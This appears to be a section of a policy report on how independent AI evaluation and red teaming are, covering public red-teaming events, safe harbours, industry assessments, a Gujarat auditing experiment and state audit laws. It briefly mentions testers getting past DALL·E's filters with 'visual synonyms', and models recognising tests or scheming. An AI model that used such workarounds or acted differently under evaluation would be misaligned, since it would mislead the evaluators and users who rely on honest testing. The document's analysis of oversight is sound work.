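Singh and colleagues raise objections that better coverage would not resolve. For their study, which Data & Society published in 2025, they conducted interviews and observed three public events. Some of them work for the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which helped to host the DEF CON exercise, so the criticism comes partly from people involved in public red teaming.

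Critics object first to the balance of power, in which a few companies decide what to build and the public looks for faults in the result. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Volunteers at these events do skilled work that developers would otherwise have to pay for, but have no say in what happens next.

The problem is worse because the events let people evaluate only systems that developers have already built. By the time the public tested the supermarket's assistant, the company would have bought the model, designed the service and announced a launch date. Testers could report the Ramadan meal plan, but it would be too late to ask whether an assistant that can't see a customer's medical history should plan meals for people on insulin.

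Organisers have replies to both points. An industry practitioner who helped organise one public event told Singh and colleagues that a broad range of people has to keep defining safety, and that a public competition seemed a natural way to do this. Kennedy and colleagues argue that working with a public body helps civil society keep its power to set the agenda. The Singapore workshops give this some support, since participants did change the list. However, CAMLIS also had a government partner, and if WIRED's sources are right, its results were not published because of the government's political worries.

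Another event, held in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, started from what people might want to use AI for. SeedAI and a local group called Black Tech Street combined red teaming with trying out uses in key areas of Black life. This format doesn't give participants control over a model's design, but it lets them ask whether the system is useful to them, a question that a contest with set targets leaves out. Singh and colleagues also value public events for teaching people how models fail as well as what they can do. An exercise could achieve that without finding any new harms.

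Third, they argue that organisers who want the public's help must make sure someone responds to the findings. IMDA has done more here than most, publishing its method, its bias list and recommendations for developers, such as hiring people with the right languages and cultural knowledge to carry out audits. But its report does not mention any developer changing a model because of what the testers found.

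IMDA's main plan was to turn the findings into an automated test that developers could run on each new model. Developers could then keep using the testers' work after the exercise ended and measure whether caste bias was falling. But the test would mean going back from an open search to a fixed list, and IMDA would need to keep some prompts secret so that developers could not train on them.

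## Independent evaluation: access, payment and who sets the scope

Suppose the supermarket hires an outside auditor to test its meal-planning assistant. It chooses her from a shortlist, pays her fee, gives her its own list of harms and decides who may read her report. Although she works for another company, the supermarket controls nearly everything that could make her work independent.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects her, who pays her, who sets the questions, how much access she gets, and who controls publication. A developer that selects the evaluator can pick a lenient one. If it also pays her, she may soften her report to win next year's contract. If it sets the questions, she will probably miss whatever it forgot to ask. If she has too little access, she may be unable to answer questions of her own. If the developer controls publication, customers may never hear about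 a serious harm she finds.

### How four kinds of evaluator compare

The ratings below describe typical arrangements. A contract or a law could change any of them.

| Condition | Invited tester | Hired auditor | Government institute | Unaffiliated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Weak: the developer invites her | Weak: the developer hires her | Strong: the government appoints its staff | Strong: she volunteers |
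| Payment | Weak: the developer usually pays | Weak: the developer pays | Strong: taxpayers pay | Strong: a university or grant pays, or nobody does |
| Questions | Partial: the developer sets priorities and she may add to them | Weak: a contract or law sets them | Partial: the institute chooses, but may need the developer's agreement | Strong: she chooses |
| Access | Good: often before release | Good for documents, variable for models | Variable: unreleased models only if the developer agrees | Poor: the public version, while her account lasts |
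| Publication | Weak: the developer decides | Weak, unless a law requires it | Partial: officials decide | Strong: she decides, though she may fear reprisals |

No type of evaluator does well on every row. An unaffiliated researcher can ask whatever she likes about fasting and diabetes, but only after customers have started using the assistant. An invited tester may get access months earlier, but on the developer's terms. A government institute doesn't depend on the developer for money, but politics can affect what it publishes, as may have happened with the CAMLIS report.

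### The safe-harbour proposal

Testing a closed model requires an account, which the developer can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith.

Terms of service usually forbid users to get round a model's safeguards or make it produce hate speech, which is what a red-team tester tries to do. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most of them at Midjourney. One artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Replacing suspended accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre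 and colleagues withhold the details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons.

Fear of suspension can affect what people test and share. According to the paper, researchers may choose milder attacks, test text instead of images, or share their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with safety research. It leaves out anyone who gave up the idea, so it may understate the problem.

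Some developers run programmes that give selected researchers better access. Applicants often hear nothing back, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A company could also favour researchers who share its views. These programmes therefore improve access but make the selection of researchers less independent.

The proposed legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue researchers, which in the United States it might otherwise do under laws against unauthorised computer access or bypassing copyright protection. In return, researchers would have to follow rules much like those for reporting security flaws. They would report problems promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, although Meta's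 and Anthropic's policies at the time allowed it to be. The promise would not cover criminal charges, so researchers could still be prosecuted in places where generating certain images is illegal whatever the purpose.

The technical safe harbour, a promise not to penalise researchers' accounts, is harder to keep because a researcher's attack can look the same as a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits vet researchers beforehand. Each organisation would give its researchers traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social-media data. A company unwilling to let others vet researchers could instead run an open appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

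OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the limits of this remained unclear. That October, many speakers at an online workshop were still calling for both kinds of protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). One of them, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, said that the law already covers security testing but should explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and toxic output. The workshop was sympathetic to the proposal, since its organisers came from Humane Intelligence and three of the universities behind it.

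A safe harbour helps most with testing for harms that developers have already listed, because their terms forbid people to provoke those harms. Testing for an unlisted harm may not need legal protection, as when someone asks a supermarket's chatbot for a Ramadan meal plan. The proposal could still improve coverage by bringing in more varied testers, some of whom would notice unlisted harms. But it would not require developers to add harm categories or respond to researchers.

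### How OpenAI uses outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the company's own account of its work with invited experts. Internal teams generally decide first what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model can probably do. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the scope.

Some exercises have fixed subjects and a set format for reporting. Others, meant to find new risks, give testers open-ended instructions. Testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies, which Ahmad and colleagues present as a new risk. So invited testers can sometimes find harms the developer hadn't thought of.

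After an exercise, OpenAI staff check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. Testers can therefore propose a harm category, but OpenAI decides whether to adopt it, and the paper doesn't report how often the company rejects such proposals.

The version of the model that testers receive also affects what they can find. A version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but not what customers will encounter. The finished product shows exactly that, but customers are already using it by then. Unreleased versions with some or all of their safeguards fall between the two, and OpenAI picks one to suit the exercise.

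Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the benefits of external red teaming and say it reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". It may, but OpenAI still selects the testers, sets the first priorities and chooses the model they test. The programme is better evidence of outsiders' useful expertise than of their independence. They also say red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", meaning that someone outside the company should set limits on acceptable risk.

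### Checking the developer's work or starting afresh

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, describes three jobs for outside assessors. It calls all of them "third-party assessments", even when the developer hires the assessor and directs the work.

In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work. She might repeat its tests, review its methods or examine whether its evidence supports its conclusions. She may find, for example, that a test meant to show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon measures only general knowledge of microbiology. Repeating a test can reveal that a small change in wording alters the result.

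In what the forum calls robustness assessment, the assessor uses her own methods. The forum's examples are the research organisations METR, which tests how well models can carry out AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming. In supplementation, a specialist joins the developer's own effort, perhaps by designing a test that its staff lack the knowledge to write.

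A reviewer who confirms a developer's findings tends to miss what the developer left out. She can recommend extra scenarios, but the forum says she works "within the developer's framework rather than proposing new approaches". She could confirm that only 1% of the supermarket assistant's answers contain medical misinformation without learning about the Ramadan meal plan.

In the earlier invented example, a system has ten harms and the in-house team can find five of them. If a second team works from the same list and finds the same five, everyone can be more confident about those harms, but coverage still can't exceed 50%. If the second team instead writes its own list and can find five harms, three of them the same, the two teams can find seven between them and the limit rises to 70%.

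Robustness assessment could provide that second list, but the forum's advice leaves the developer plenty of influence. For adversarial testing, it suggests giving assessors the developer's categories of acceptable and unacceptable content and known weaknesses. This saves time, but assessors also learn where the developer has already looked and what it counts as a harm. The forum also allows a sufficiently independent team inside the company to do the open-ended work.

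All three jobs also belong to the industry's "frontier safety frameworks", which deal with severe dangers such as biological weapons and mostly leave out ordinary harms to customers. The forum's explanation for moving slowly on outside assessment is reasonable. It says that few organisations can do this work securely and well, and that their methods differ so much that their results are hard to compare. It wants accreditation and common standards, which would make assessors more reliable. But if every accredited assessor used the same standard list, they could all miss the same problems.

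### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditor payment comes from a two-year randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have to submit a yearly audit (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably invented at least part of their data.

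The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. If an auditor invented the figures for five plants, the engineers had about a two-in-three chance of revisiting at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

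Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit in 29% of readings, often giving a value just below it. The new rules reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the change.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of a few extreme readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

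This pattern probably arose because honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to expect penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which rule had the largest effect. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the rules depend on one another. Without re-measurement, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report inaccurately.

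### From factories to chatbots

An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor has the same kind of power as a factory owner in Gujarat. The experiment is good evidence that this power can corrupt reporting, and that changing who assigns and pays auditors can help reduce the problem. It is much weaker evidence about coverage, because the auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, and even an honest report could have missed a harmful discharge that wasn't on the list.

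Copying the accuracy bonus could even make coverage worse. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched the engineers'. If two evaluators test the supermarket's assistant and only one thinks of Ramadan, a rule that rewards agreement would make her extra finding look like an error. An AI version could use repeat tests to check failure rates in agreed categories and pay separately for new harms that blinded raters confirm.

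Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of fairly similar plants, whereas there are few leading AI developers and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few qualified assessors. Assigning one of three evaluators at random would achieve little if all three think alike. Central payment would be easier to copy, because evaluators, however few, would no longer need to please a developer to earn a living.

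Re-measurement is also harder for AI, because two raters may honestly disagree about whether a meal plan is dangerous, whereas two laboratories should roughly agree on how much sulphur dioxide a chimney emits. An AI regulator would have to allow for such disagreement before accusing an evaluator of leniency. It would also have to be willing to penalise developers, who may otherwise ignore honest reports, as the less polluting plants in Gujarat apparently did.

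### What an auditor may examine in Illinois

Illinois was the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require yearly independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It had passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

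From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but payment can't depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

Those rules prevent the crudest form of corruption, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year. Suppose a lenient auditor has a 90% chance of being rehired each year and a strict one has a 60% chance. The lenient auditor can expect nine more contracts (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and the strict one only one and a half (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Being strict would therefore reduce an auditor's expected income, even though no individual payment would depend on the result. The audit rules in Illinois also set no limit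 on how long an auditor may stay with one developer. Even the old system in Gujarat stopped a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row.

The act is stronger on access and publication. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may make them read it on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and the full text of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as possible.

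The audit's scope is much narrower. Auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, and the developer writes its own framework and sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. Auditors have to describe any significant departures from the rules and recommend ways to improve compliance. They have no duty to test the model themselves or search for other harms.

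Legislators limited the subject further by defining catastrophic risk. The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The definition would not cover the supermarket's assistant putting a thousand people with diabetes in hospital in separate incidents.

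That may be a sensible limit for a law about catastrophes, but these audits can't address the complaint that developers overlook harms users would name. Other parts of the act give outsiders a slightly larger role. Developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose in their launch reports how far outside evaluators took part. Those evaluators could use their own methods if the developer agreed. Members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents to the state. A single injury can qualify, but only if it results from something like a loss of control over the model or tampering with its weights, so an injury from a dangerous meal plan would not count.

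### California's registry and evaluators inside companies

California has focused on who may audit AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on the subject, according to the trade news site CIO Dive. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 covers how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

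The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an earlier draft of the bill, explains that the registry grew out of a plan to set minimum standards for audits under any state statute. A summary of the bill before it became law, by the news organisation CalMatters, adds that registered auditors could not stop their employees from blowing the whistle or punish them for it. The state could investigate violations and remove an auditor from the registry.

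The threat of removal from the registry would give auditors a reason to follow the rules, much as the possible loss of certification did for Gujarat's auditors. But Gujarat had that penalty for years while false readings continued, so the effect will depend largely on whether anyone checks the auditors' work. A registry also doesn't determine what auditors look for. If another law requires them to check compliance with particular rules, they will check those and can miss whatever the rules leave out.

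In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could learn about early models and internal tests that unaffiliated researchers never see. But they could also come to share the company's assumptions, and they would know a lot about what it hoped to find. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. A company could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators and having someone else pay them.

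Whether embedded evaluators improve coverage will depend on their right to add harm categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also covers external evaluators, raises the same issue. An evaluator at the supermarket's supplier might want to test for advice that is true in general but dangerous to the person who asked, a category missing from the developer's list. She can correct that omission if she can add the category, run the test and publish the failure rate without permission, but it will probably remain if she can only check whether staff followed the company's framework.

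### The case for insiders

Developers' own staff can test a model while there is still time to change it. Outsiders need an invitation to do so, which legal concerns or trade secrets may make impractical. Staff can also repeat a test on every new version, whereas Ahmad and colleagues point out that an outside team's findings may soon be out of date because systems change so often after release.

Some findings could help criminals, such as a prompt that reliably extracts instructions for a weapon, so developers have reason to limit who sees them. That does not justify using only employees as testers. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors may be particularly helpful with highly specialised or classified subjects, where developers can lack data or expertise. A government laboratory may also be able to test these subjects more safely than a technology company.

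Insiders can also fix what they find. When outside testers got past the filters on OpenAI's DALL·E with "visual synonyms" for forbidden sexual content, the company strengthened its safeguards before release. An unaffiliated researcher who found the same trick after launch would have had to persuade the company to act while people were using DALL·E.

Some facts are available only to developers, such as how many people have had a certain kind of conversation. Reuel and colleagues found that this is also true of much of the information about energy use and working conditions. Insiders also know the product. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's AI red team, told the 2024 workshop that knowing a product well helps her team understand the harm it could do. Stanford HAI reports that her team still brings in outside experts and colleagues from elsewhere in Microsoft to make its testing more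 varied.

Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access could give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. An evaluator who sells safety testing might also have a reason to exaggerate risks, while one who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to play them down. Outside auditors may not be honest, which is why engineers in Gujarat re-measured the auditors' readings.

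These are good arguments for letting insiders do most of the testing and all of the repairs, but much weaker ones for giving the developer sole control of the harm list or of what the public learns. The supermarket's engineers could keep testing every version of the assistant while an independently run fund paid a smaller outside team. The supermarket would give that team early access and the customer complaints it had collected, and the team could add harm categories. If the team found a dangerous meal plan, the engineers would have time to fix the fault before the results were published.

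### Which condition addresses which criticism

The table adds the conflict of interest that Feffer and colleagues described to the three criticisms from Kennedy and colleagues.

| Criticism | Condition that matters most | What would satisfy it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing is not sufficiently blinded | Access, set separately for each role | Some testers know the safeguards and others don't; raters don't know the version; engineers don't see the prompts until the ratings are final | The writing style may reveal the version, or the model may recognise the test |
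| The developer chooses the harm categories | Who sets the questions | Evaluators can add a category, test for it and report the result | The evaluators' own list will have gaps too |
| The teams are too alike | Who selects the evaluators | Someone other than the developer chooses some of them, and a safe harbour protects those who volunteer | Outsiders may share the same training and habits as insiders |
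| The developer may soften or ignore bad news | Who pays and who controls publication | A central fund pays, another team repeats some tests, and evaluators can publish after giving the developer time to fix the fault | Publication may change little if nobody can penalise the developer |
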